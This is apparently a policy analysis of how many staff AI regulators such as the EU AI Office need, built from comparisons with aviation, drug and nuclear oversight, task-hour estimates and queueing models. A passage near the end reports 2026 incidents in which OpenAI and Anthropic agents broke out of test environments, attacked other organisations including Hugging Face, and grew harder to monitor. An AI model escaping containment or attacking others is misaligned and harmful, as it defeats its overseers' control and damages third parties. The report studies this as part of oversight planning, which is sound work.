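The Digital Services Act is a closer match because the Commission enforces both laws against large technology companies. But its enforcement team was new and changing quickly, so the estimate depends heavily on the year of the staff count. Stein and colleagues divided 50 staff, a figure from a recruitment campaign, by $14 billion of platform revenue. That ratio would imply about 90 staff for a $25 billion AI industry, while the promised team of 200 would imply about 360.

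Christoph reports Pour Demain's conclusion that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate, but not the calculation behind the figure of 160. As a rough check using the workload formula, 160 people working 1,500 productive hours each would provide 240,000 hours a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028 is 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP, which would allow 5,000 hours for each. The safety unit proposed by the Code's drafters would have about 3,100 hours per model. Whether either is enough depends on how long the tasks take, and these hours would also have to cover older models, incidents and enforcement.

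The proposed staff numbers for the AI Office may need to rise because its job has grown. Voss wrote before the EU's 2026 amendments gave the office sole supervision of some AI systems, such as those that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Christoph expects these duties to add to the office's staffing problem.

### The case for a smaller regulator

A regulator could probably manage with fewer people than the aviation ratio suggests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the EU's rules on systemic risk reach only 5 to 15 companies worldwide. With 100 staff, the safety unit would have 7 to 20 people per company, and with 3,900 it would have at least 260 per company, more than Voss wanted for the two units together.

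The AI Act also requires less of officials than aviation law does. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can use it, and the FDA reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act generally does not require a regulator to approve an AI system before it reaches the market. Companies mostly assess their own compliance, and officials can choose which claims to examine. A regulator that checks a sample needs fewer staff than one that must approve every product, although it will miss more problems.

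Private auditors can further reduce the number of staff a regulator needs. In the regimes for credit ratings, radio devices and company accounts, public bodies mainly oversee private ones, and Stein and colleagues scale each public body to fewer than 30 staff. Other organisations still have to do much of the work. The risks in these industries are also better understood than those of advanced AI.

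Governments could share the work as well. The EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing common ways to evaluate models and document the results. Christoph suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on information gathered under the EU's rules. If one country's institute has tested a model for hacking ability, another could review the results instead of repeating the test. Regulators would still need to judge whether those results showed a breach of their own laws, and developers might object to officials passing on confidential material.

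Stein and colleagues suggest that regulators handle busy periods by keeping a pool of approved experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance. A regulator could then hire extra testers when several developers release models in the same month, without employing them all year. This works only if the experts are free in those months, when developers will also want their help.

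These arguments weaken the case for thousands of staff, but a regulator with only a few dozen would struggle, because it needs some expertise however few companies it oversees. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the AI Office with METR, an organisation that tests advanced models almost entirely for risks from autonomous action. METR employs 30 people for this one area. A team of that size for each of four risks, such as hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and mass manipulation, would total 120 people, not counting lawyers. Some of METR's staff do research that a regulator could borrow, so 30 per risk may be more than it needs. Even at half that size, the four teams would need 60 specialists.

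## Estimates built up from tasks and hours

A bottom-up estimate applies the workload formula described earlier to a list of the regulator's tasks. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear material already plan this way, and their experience gives some idea of how accurate the method would be for AI.

### Aviation inspectors

The FAA employs about 4,000 safety inspectors, who oversee airlines' maintenance and certify that new aircraft are fit to fly. Congress ordered an outside review of how the agency decides how many it needs, which led to the National Research Council's *Staffing Standards for Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2007). The Council, part of the US National Academies, expected five developments to drive the future need for inspectors:

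- more advanced technology in cockpits and air traffic systems
- more variants of existing aircraft and equipment
- growth in regional airlines and private flying
- maintenance moving to outside firms and to other countries
- new manufacturing methods

A staffing estimate based only on the number of flights would account for growth in flying but leave out most of the other changes that add to inspectors' work. If a contractor abroad starts servicing an aircraft, the aircraft flies the same routes as before, but an inspector has to travel much further to check the work. AI regulators face similar complications because developers release several variants of one model and often rent their computers from another company.

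The FAA introduced a new staffing model in October 2009. After the fatal Colgan Air accident that year, Congress told the Transport Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) to evaluate how the agency assigns its inspectors. The resulting 2013 audit, *FAA Lacks a Reliable Model*, found that the model used "incomplete, inaccurate and outdated data", as quoted in Safety+Health's *FAA should improve safety inspector staffing methods, OIG says*. The FAA had also not set measures of the model's effectiveness or won its inspectors' support, both of which the National Research Council had recommended.

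Managers did not fully trust the results either. *Government Watchdog Knocks FAA on Safety*, by the aircraft repair trade association ARSA, reports that regional offices followed different staffing processes and made inconsistent, subjective decisions.

Congress ordered another update in 2018, and the FAA reported in November 2019 that it had finished, according to OIG's *New Audit Announcements*. The auditors later found progress, but the agency still had to check the accuracy of the model's estimates. Transportation Today's *FAA needs to assess accuracy of staffing estimates, audit finds* adds that, more than twelve years after the review, the FAA had yet to act on three of the Council's recommendations, including performance measures.

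The missing performance measures matter more than the poor data. A staffing model can calculate how many people are needed to complete a list of inspections, but unless the agency also measures how many problems those inspections catch, it can't tell whether the list is too long or too short. The FAA struggled with this even though its industry's companies, aircraft and accidents are all recorded in detail, and an AI regulator would start with much less information.

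### Drug reviewers

The FDA has a more successful method. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the agency's review work. An application that needs clinical data costs $4.6 million in fiscal year 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Each year the FDA forecasts its workload, and if it needs more reviewers it can raise the total that companies pay. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025) describes the calculation:

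1. Forecast how many submissions of each type will arrive next year.
2. Multiply each forecast by the average hours that staff spent on that type over the past three years, and divide by 2,080 to get full-time equivalent staff. Subtract the staff already available, counting planned recruits and expected departures.
3. Let managers adjust the gap for things the formula can't capture, such as how many people the agency can realistically hire.
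4. Multiply the remaining posts by the full cost of each.

The 2,080 hours are a year of 40-hour weeks with no holidays, so the FDA allows separately for leave, training and administration. The earlier calculation for an invented AI regulator has a similar effect but is simpler, because it counts only 1,500 productive hours per person.

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) works through the steps for the two centres that review prescription drugs:

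| | Drug centre | Biologics centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff available for direct review (FTE) | 2,055 | 492 |
| Staff needed for forecast workload | 2,078 | 507 |
| Gap | 23 | 15 |
| Posts added after managers' adjustment | 4 | 0 |
| Yearly cost per post | $380,675 | $372,270 |

Managers lowered the estimated staffing gaps partly because other funds were already paying for some of the posts. The four remaining posts went to rare diseases, where review work was growing disproportionately fast.

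The forecasts behind these figures also show that major decisions make up only a small part of a regulator's work. For 2025, the drug centre expected 133 applications for new medicines, along with 3,783 meetings with companies and 10,788 active files on experimental drugs. An estimate of AI oversight that counts only model releases could similarly leave out many smaller tasks.

#### How accurate the forecasts are

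Eastern Research Group, a consultancy the FDA hired to evaluate the method, compared forecasts with the staff time the work later took. The forecasts for prescription drugs for 2021 to 2024 ranged from 4.7 per cent too low to 9.6 per cent too high. The 2024 forecast for generic drugs was 5.8 per cent too low.

The report's appendix shows that forecasts for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, were 17.6 per cent too low in 2023 and 24.3 per cent too low in 2024. This contradicts the report's summary, which gives errors below 10 per cent in every year for biosimilars too. Eastern Research Group attributes the low forecasts to the small number of submissions and the shortage of past data.

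An AI regulator would have both of these problems. Suppose it correctly forecasts an average of 30 new models a year, and developers release them independently of each other. Chance alone would still typically move the count by five or six in either direction, or about 18 per cent. The regulator can reduce this problem by hiring enough staff for a somewhat busier year than average.

A forecast can also match the recorded hours and still leave a regulator short of staff. The FDA's average is based on the time reviewers spent on each submission, which may differ from the time a good review needs. If overworked reviewers start to hurry, the average falls, and so does the formula's estimate of how many staff are needed.

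The averages come from a large set of time records. FDA staff used to log their hours for only eight weeks a year but now log them year-round. By October 2022, the system held more than 13.5 million entries from about 10,600 users. The method for forecasting the number of future submissions mattered less. The agency began with machine learning, then switched to simpler statistical models, which made smaller errors.

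#### What the forecasts leave out

The formula covers only 25 to 42 per cent of the hours in the three programmes. The rest goes on leave, administration, training, research, policy and guidance. The share covered stays steady from year to year, so the FDA can still estimate total hours from the hours it forecasts. A new AI regulator couldn't assume a steady share, because it would spend unusually long on guidance and research in its first years.

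The formula also did not cover inspections when the evaluation appeared. The FDA had designed a version for inspections related to generic drugs but had not used it. The formula's good record therefore comes from work that reviewers mostly do at their desks.

#### Limits on hiring

The managers' adjustment has always lowered the number of new posts. In 2023, the drug centre's formula showed a gap of 151 staff, and managers asked for 27. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Needs More Than 300 Additional FTEs* reports that under the new formula the agency needed over 300 more people, at an extra cost of $98.7 million, but funded only a small fraction of them. The agency doubted that it could hire the rest and also considered the cost to companies. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) reports that the adjustment for 2026 was zero because the agency expected its normal fee income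 to cover any new staff.

The drug centre also caps recruitment at the largest net gain in staff it achieved in any of the previous five years. The cap keeps the FDA from charging companies for posts it can't fill, and is sensible for an agency whose workload changes slowly. In a fast-growing field, the same cap would stop a regulator from recruiting faster than it had before. An AI regulator would do better to publish separate figures for the staff it needs and the staff it can hire, so that lawmakers can see the shortfall.

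### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. Its standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, limits the routine inspection that each type of site can receive in a year. The agreement measures inspection in person-days, each of which is a day when one inspector has access to the site for up to eight hours.

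| Type of site | Most routine inspection in a year (person-days) |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Site with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is higher |
| Other site | 100 + 0.4 × E |

Here E is the amount of nuclear material that the site holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater, measured in effective kilograms, which give more weight to more highly enriched uranium. Because the limit depends on the square root of E, it grows more slowly than the amount of material. A plutonium site with 400 effective kilograms can receive up to 600 person-days, and one with four times as much can receive up to 1,200.

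These figures are ceilings that governments negotiated, so they don't measure how long a good inspection takes. They also count only time at the site, not travel, preparation or laboratory work. The formula covers only sites that a country has declared, so it can't show how many people it takes to find hidden ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run much of a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites.

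### How long it takes to assess one AI model

The most detailed figures for AI are in an appendix to the paper by Stein and colleagues. They sent a worksheet to specialists in auditing advanced AI and received 11 responses, three from people at AI developers, three from regulators' auditing teams, two from universities and three from non-profit organisations. The specialists estimated the staff time needed to assess one model, or one significant update such as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

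The worksheet had one column for staff time in the first half of 2024 and another for the staff time needed one to three years later, or roughly 2025 to 2027, if AI proved highly critical. "Highly critical" meant that AI's risks were severe and uncertain and that developers' claims were costly to check. The often large figures in the second column are therefore predictions for a dangerous technology, not the staff time an evaluation took in 2024.

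This table converts the second column into person-months and combines some of the smaller tasks. A person-month is one person's full working time for a month.

| Task | Person-months for one model |
|---|---|
| Experts trying to draw out dangerous knowledge, for example about weapons | 10–100 |
| Testing what the model can do with extra tools, and how it tends to behave | 10–100 |
| Studying how people use and respond to the model | 10–100 |
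| Studying its wider effects on society | 10–100 |
| Judging the evidence from all model tests | 3–20 |
| Managing the model tests | 2–5 |
| Recording how the developer built and tested the model | 1–2 |
| Running standard benchmarks | 0.7–1.8 |
| Testing cybersecurity | 2–5 |
| Judging the security evidence | 1–3 |
| Managing the security audit | 0.5–1 |
| Auditing the training data | 2.7–9.5 |
| Auditing the company's governance | 1.2–8.8 |
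| **Total** | **54–456** |

Each original range is an 80 per cent confidence interval, so the specialists thought there was a one-in-five chance that the true figure lay outside it. Adding up the low ends and the high ends separately exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because errors in different tasks would partly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel completely, since a model that is hard to test in one way is probably hard to test in others.

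The four largest tasks make up about three-quarters of the low total and nearly nine-tenths of the high one. They are also the tasks people have the least experience doing. The same specialists estimated that in early 2024 a study of how people use a model took fewer than five person-months, and a study of its effects on society took one to five. Their ranges for the following years start at ten person-months for both. The estimates for testing cybersecurity barely change between the columns, probably because companies have paid for such tests for decades.

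Stein and colleagues report that the time needed depends on how new the capability is, how many areas of risk the auditors examine in depth, and whether they already have working test equipment. They assume that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. If a dozen auditors spent a month on each threat, four threats would take 48 person-months, near the middle of the range of 10 to 100 for one of the large tasks. Much of that range may come from disagreement about how many threats to cover, which is mostly for policymakers to decide.

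### Staff for a year of assessments

Suppose a regulator assesses 30 models a year. This is close to the 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2026. Dividing the person-months by twelve gives the staff:

- at 30 person-months per model: 30 × 30 ÷ 12 = 75 FTE
- at 200 person-months per model: 30 × 200 ÷ 12 = 500 FTE

The lower case covers the benchmarks, the security audit and both kinds of adversarial testing, each at the bottom of its range, plus time to judge the results. It omits the studies of users and society and the audits of data and governance. The higher case covers every task, with the four large ones taking about 40 person-months each and the others near the middle of their ranges.

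The specialists estimated how long the work takes, regardless of who does it. If developers or private auditors collect the evidence and officials only judge it, the regulator's share of that time falls sharply.

| What the regulator does | Person-months per model | Staff for 30 models (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges evidence that others collect | 4.5–24 | 11–60 |
| Runs the main tests at minimum depth | 30 | 75 |
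| Does every task at its lowest estimate | 54 | 135 |
| Does every task at moderate depth | 200 | 500 |
| Does every task at its highest estimate | 456 | 1,140 |

These figures can replace the invented 900 hours per model used earlier. At 1,500 productive hours a year, a person works 125 hours a month, so 900 hours is about seven person-months. That is enough to judge evidence but far too little to run the tests. The 100-person safety unit that drafters of the EU's Code of Practice proposed would have about 25 person-months for each new model forecast for 2028, and Pour Demain's 160 supervisors would have 40. Either group could run the main tests at close to minimum depth if it had no other work.

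The estimate of 75 covers only assessments of new models and excludes work on incidents, complaints, enforcement and guidance. It also treats a person's year as twelve full months of testing, with no holidays or training. In the FDA's prescription drug centre, the review work that the formula covers takes up 38 per cent of all hours in the programme. If assessments took the same share of an AI regulator's time, 75 FTE of testing would need a staff of about 200, and 500 would need about 1,300. The true share could be quite different, but a regulator with only 75 staff would certainly fall behind on 75 FTE of testing.

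At the FDA's cost per post, 75 people would cost about $29 million a year and 500 would cost about $190 million. These sums are probably too low for an AI regulator, because developers compete to hire the same specialists.

The range of 75 to 500 overlaps with the 160 to 720 staff that the medical and aviation ratios gave for a $25 billion AI industry. This is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates come from the same paper, though from different data, and ranges this wide were almost certain to overlap.

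The number of assessments also depends partly on which updates the regulator counts as significant. The specialists assumed that a significant update would take as much work as a full assessment, and developers update their models often. If twice as many releases counted as significant, the staff needed would double unless officials could reuse earlier results. A regulator could save a great deal of time by defining in advance which changes require a new assessment and which need only a short check.

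### Visits to data centres

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would also send inspectors to data centres, the buildings that house the chips used for training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are processing. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the training runs the developer had declared.

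The chance of catching an undeclared run depends on how many chips the inspectors sample and on what fraction of the site's chips took part:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − fraction of chips involved)^(chips sampled)*

If 1 per cent of the chips took part, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This is true whether the site has 30,000 chips or 300,000, so a larger data centre doesn't necessarily take longer to inspect.

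Larger sites take longer to inspect if inspectors have to catch a run of a fixed size, rather than one that uses a fixed share of the site's chips. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1 per cent of a site with 100,000 chips but only 0.1 per cent of a site with a million, so the sample needed to find it rises from about 300 chips to about 3,000. If checking each chip takes half an hour, the work rises from 150 hours to 1,500. Fixed and relative compute thresholds differ in the same way.

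The number of staff then depends on how many sites the agreement covers and how closely inspectors watch each one. The table shows three levels of inspection for every 100 data centres. It assumes that each day on site requires another day for travel, preparation and analysis, and that an inspector works 1,500 productive hours a year, or about 188 days.

| Level of inspection | Days on site per data centre | Staff per 100 data centres (FTE) |
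|---|---|---|
| One visit a year by four people for five days | 20 | 21 |
| The IAEA's ceiling for a reactor | 50 | 53 |
| The lowest ceiling the IAEA can set for a plutonium site | 450 | 480 |

Four people working five days have 160 hours, just enough to check 300 chips at half an hour each. The reactor ceiling would allow two such visits, with some time left to review records and interview staff. The third level is close to having two inspectors on site every working day.

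These figures are much less certain than the ones for assessing models. The half-hour per chip and the extra day for each day on site are assumptions, and trial inspections could easily show either to be wrong. Sites are also hard to count, because one company may spread a training run over several buildings, while another rents out space in a single building to dozens of customers. An agreement would also need staff to search for undeclared data centres, which the table does not include.

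Since the EU's AI Office cannot enter premises to inspect general-purpose models, these inspectors would probably belong to a new international body.

### Which inputs are measured

The FDA can defend its staffing figures because it measures the hours each case takes, while the equivalent figures for AI still come mostly from expert opinion. The main inputs to the estimates above vary considerably in reliability, and a regulator could improve nearly all of them through its ordinary work.

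| Input | Current basis | How a regulator could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| New models per year | Forecasts that fit actual numbers up to mid-2025 | Count the notifications developers send |
| Hours for benchmarks and security tests | Estimates from people in fields with established practice | Record staff time on each test |
| Hours for adversarial tests | Estimates that differ by a factor of ten | Record time by threat and by depth of test |
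| Hours for studies of users and society | Estimates for methods that hardly existed in early 2024 | Run a few pilot studies |
| Share of time spent on assessments | Borrowed from the FDA | Record all staff time, including administration |
| Hours per data-centre visit | Assumption | Hold trial inspections at volunteers' sites |

Keeping time records costs little at first, but the records take time to become useful. The FDA averages three years of data, so an AI regulator that began in August 2026 would have a comparable average in August 2029. By then, the hours from its first year would describe tests of outdated models. The regulator may have to give recent cases more weight, which would make its average less stable. The FAA's experience suggests that it should also record what each assessment found, to see whether longer assessments find more problems.

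The estimates from Stein and colleagues are more than two years old, and newer models could take more or fewer hours to test. Testers need more time for a model that can work alone for hours, because they have to read what it did, but they can save time by reusing tests from a previous assessment.

### Spare capacity and queues

The workload formula gives the smallest team that could finish a year's work if the work arrived evenly. But developers release models on their own schedules, and incidents happen without warning. A regulator with exactly enough staff for an average month will fall behind in a busy one, and it can't catch up using staff hours that went unused in earlier, quieter months.

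Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly delays grow. In the simplest model, one team handles one case at a time, cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. Utilisation is the fraction of time that the team is busy. The average wait before work starts on a case is:

*average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × average time per case*

| Utilisation | Average wait, in multiples of the time per case | Wait if a case takes one month |
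|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 month |
| 80% | 4 | 4 months |
| 90% | 9 | 9 months |
| 95% | 19 | 19 months |

Raising utilisation from 80 to 95 per cent gets about a fifth more work out of the same team but makes the average wait nearly five times as long. At 100 per cent the queue keeps growing. At 80 per cent, the team's one idle day in five keeps the wait to four months, although a manager might reasonably see that idle time as a reason to cut staff.

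A real regulator would have several teams, which would make waits much shorter if any team could take the next case. With five interchangeable teams instead of one, the average wait at 80 per cent utilisation drops from four times the length of a case to about half of it. At 95 per cent, it drops from 19 times to 3.5 times. The waits in the table would halve if all cases took the same time, and would lengthen if releases came in clusters.

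The lower staffing estimate can be reworked to allow for this. If an assessment takes a team of 30 people one month, each team can complete 12 a year, and 30 assessments need two and a half teams. This is the earlier figure of 75 people, with no time to spare. With real teams arriving at random demand, the choice looks like this:

| Teams | Staff (FTE) | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
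| 2.5 | 75 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 3 | 90 | 83% | About 6 weeks |
| 4 | 120 | 63% | About 6 days |

Adding the fourth team increases the staff by a third and removes most of the delay. Whether the extra team is worth the money depends on the law. The EU generally does not require approval before release, so during a six-week wait people would be using a model that the regulator had not checked. Under a licensing system, the same wait would delay the release, and the developer would press the regulator to hurry or skip tests.

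Specialisation makes the problem worse. If one team tests only for biological weapons and another only for hacking, neither can take over the other's backlog, so waits are as long as if each team worked alone. Training people to cover both areas would shorten the queues without adding posts, though it takes time away from testing. Quiet weeks are a good time for this training and for building tests for the next models.

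## What existing AI oversight bodies employ and get done

When the EU AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, its safety unit had 38 people. That is about half the lower task-based estimate of 75 full-time staff needed to test 30 new models a year, and the unit also has other work to do. The UK's AI Security Institute is larger but has no law to enforce.

| Body | Date of staff figure | Total staff | Staff on advanced models | Budget | Powers over developers |
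|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | July 2026 | 145 | 38 in the safety unit | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) | Can demand information, test models and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2025 | About 250 | About 90 technical staff | £100 million at launch in 2023 | None, so it relies on developers' cooperation |
| Germany's national authority | Draft law | 100 FTE proposed | None, because the AI Office oversees these models | – | Would enforce the AI Act for most other AI systems |

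The AI Office's staff figures come from a Commission official quoted by Soares. Transformer gives the UK figures and both budgets, and Gardhouse and colleagues report the German proposal.

The staff figures for advanced models cover different groups. The EU's 38 people are the entire staff of one unit, most with technical backgrounds, while the UK's 90 are the technical staff of a whole institute, including people who do long-term research. The budgets are also hard to compare, since the £100 million was start-up money and dividing it by today's staff would not give a yearly cost per person.

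American oversight is difficult to add to the table because agencies with other jobs do much of it. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and began by testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. Under California's 2025 law on advanced AI, reports of serious incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general seeks penalties. New York's RAISE Act places its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. A staff total for California's emergency office would mostly count people who prepare for fires, floods and earthquakes. For such agencies, staff hours spent on AI would be a much better measure than headcount.

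### How many people work at the AI Office

Staff totals for the AI Office range from 125 to 145, mainly because they date from different times. Transformer reported more than 125 staff in autumn 2025. Agence Europe reported more than 140 in 2026, citing a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The official quoted by Soares gave 145 in July 2026. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still listed more than 125 after May 2026, so it was probably out of date.

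The office has also grown slowly. It planned to add 35 people in 2025, but by July 2026 it had gained only about 20, an increase of 16 per cent. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk rises by 71 per cent during 2026.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit alone at 36 people on 28 July. Soares gave 38 two days later, and Virkkunen's earlier answer had given over 40. People may have left in the meantime, or the counts may treat temporary staff and vacancies differently. The difference hardly affects the comparison with the workload, since 36 people would cover 48 per cent of the 75 FTE and 40 would cover 53 per cent.

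Estimates of how many people work on enforcement differ more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, told Soares that only about 35 did. That is roughly the size of the safety unit. Counting everyone in both that unit and the 34-person regulation and compliance unit gives 72, or half of the office.

AP reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are separate from the 38 people already in the safety unit. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the new posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. They therefore added nobody to the team that began enforcement in August.

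If the EU approves and fills all 38 new posts, the office will have about 183 staff. Assigning all the new staff to the safety unit would double it to 76 people, just enough to run the main tests on 30 models at minimum depth and do nothing else. Splitting the posts between the safety and compliance units would bring their combined staff to 110, far short of the more than 200 that Voss wanted by the end of 2025.

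### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, so he is close to the events. Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August, and Virkkunen told Euractiv the same day that they had gone out that week, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that Virkkunen also posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. Her post may explain Mondaq's date.

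One set of requests concerned safety and security. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These questions went to some of the most advanced developers but not to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with several. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

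The other set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq say that more than 30 companies received this set, while Borak and Boursorama give that number for both sets combined. Either way, the office had formally questioned dozens of companies across the US, Europe and Asia within a month of gaining its powers.

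Sending a standard questionnaire to 30 companies takes little more work than sending it to five, but someone has to read every reply. If two officials spent a week on each reply, 30 replies would take about 2,400 hours, or 1.6 full-time posts for a year, which the office can manage. The workload grows when answers are incomplete or contradict other evidence, because officials then have to write separate questions for each company. Companies that don't answer also create work. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if it ignores that too.

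#### Follow-up to December 2026

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had answered by 9 November, eleven weeks after the first requests, and that officials were still analysing the replies. She also said that on 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations.

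Officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk, they also asked how the companies had since changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says that OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests from the Commission and that their replies arrived on 24 November. The November questions were probably the second request, since AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on the Commission's questions to the two companies.

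In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Even on the earlier date, proceedings would begin about five months after the Hugging Face intrusion. A lack of staff may explain some of the delay, but the office also had to wait for replies and handle a dispute over whether the law applies. A larger team could finish the analysis sooner but could not shorten companies' response deadlines.

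### What the staff produce

Most of the AI Office's known enforcement work up to December 2026 consists of sending these requests and analysing the answers. The office also had other duties. In mid-November it briefed the Advisory Forum, a group of outside organisations that advises on the AI Act, about its enforcement and innovation work and recent technical developments. The AI Board, which brings together representatives of national governments, met two days later. The office had also drafted a template to help organisations assess how some high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights, and the Commission was asking the public for comments on it.

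Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office. Many involve producing guidance that companies need in order to comply, which can reduce later enforcement work but requires the same lawyers and technical staff as model oversight. Dividing information requests by 145 employees would therefore make the office look much less productive than it is.

#### Evaluations at the UK institute

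The UK institute specialises in testing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, or about 15 a year. Dividing its roughly 90 technical staff by 15 gives six person-years of technical work per model.

That figure is a rough upper limit. Many of the technical staff develop new tests or study safety methods, and the team was smaller in its first year. The tests also ranged from short checks to long investigations, which an average doesn't show.

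Specialists consulted by Stein and colleagues estimated that a full assessment of one model would take 54 to 456 person-months. The UK average is near the bottom of that range even if it includes all of the institute's research. But the specialists' total also included audits and assumed that AI had become highly dangerous. The UK record therefore supports the lower estimates for testing but is little help in estimating how much work a complete audit would take.

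#### The Hugging Face investigation

The testing organisation METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved during the July 2026 intrusion. Its work gives some idea of how long it can take to investigate a serious incident. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and METR published its findings on 26 August.

That period had 28 working days. Two people working full-time would have spent just under three person-months on the case, and ten would have spent about 13. If all of METR's roughly 30 employees had worked on nothing else, the total would have been 40 person-months. The true figure is probably well below that, because METR had other projects and may not have started on the first day.

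METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending one minute on each would take about 1,170 hours, or more than nine person-months. Investigators would have to search the material with software, or read only a sample and risk missing something important. The amount of evidence depends on how many agents are involved, so two incidents caused by the same model can require very different amounts of work.

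A case requiring 13 person-months of work would take only about 3 per cent of the AI Office safety unit's working time in a year. But if ten people handled it at once, a quarter of the unit's staff would be occupied for nearly six weeks, and planned evaluations would have to wait, as in the queueing model described earlier.

METR published its findings more than two months before the AI Office sent its November questions. Comparing the two is slightly unfair to the AI Office because their jobs differed. METR set out to explain what the agents did, while the AI Office has to establish what happened across several incidents and build a case that can hold up in court. METR's speed also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because only OpenAI could supply some of the records METR needed.

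### Why posts stay empty

Low pay is the most obvious obstacle to recruitment. According to Transformer, job advertisements for the AI Office in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax on these salaries, but technical workers at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year, at least eight times the top of the EU range. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, considers the salaries good for almost any other sector but uncompetitive for people with AI expertise.

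Paying each of the safety unit's 38 people another $200,000 a year would cost about $7.6 million. That would narrow the pay gap with the leading companies, though not close it, and would cost little compared with training an advanced model. The Commission would have difficulty doing this even if it had the money. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from private companies.

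The office also loses some candidates because applications take several months and they accept other jobs while they wait. Senior posts have taken longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty at least nine months later, and so was the post of head of the safety unit. The office has since appointed an adviser, according to Mätzler.

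Nationality rules reduce the number of candidates. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission also faces pressure to employ people from all 27 member states. Baneth doubts that a formal rule requires this balance and thinks it reflects a political preference. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few AI experts are EU citizens. Many of those experts move to the US for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

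At least two members of the AI Office left for the UK institute in 2025. That is a small loss for an office of more than 125, but it can be a serious one for a small technical team if the people leaving have rare knowledge. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved the other way, from the UK institute to the EU's safety unit, where she works with a former Google employee and a researcher from Oxford.

Recruits don't add a full year of work in their first year because they have to learn the law, the office's procedures and its tests. Some posts may also require a security clearance before a person can see sensitive material, and experienced colleagues have to spend time training recruits.

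If the safety unit wanted to double from 38 to 76 people in two years, and 10 per cent of its staff left each year, it would need about 49 recruits, 38 for the new posts and 11 to replace people who leave. If each recruit needed six months of training and took up a fifth of a colleague's time during it, training 25 recruits a year would use about 2.5 FTE of experienced staff. If hiring also took six months, a post the EU funded in January would not be filled by a fully trained employee until the following January.

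The departure rate and training time are invented, but the AI Office's record suggests that doubling one unit in two years would be hard. The whole office gained only about 20 people between autumn 2025 and July 2026. At that pace, it could just about double the safety unit by giving it nearly every new post, but the other five units would hardly grow.

### How the UK institute hired faster

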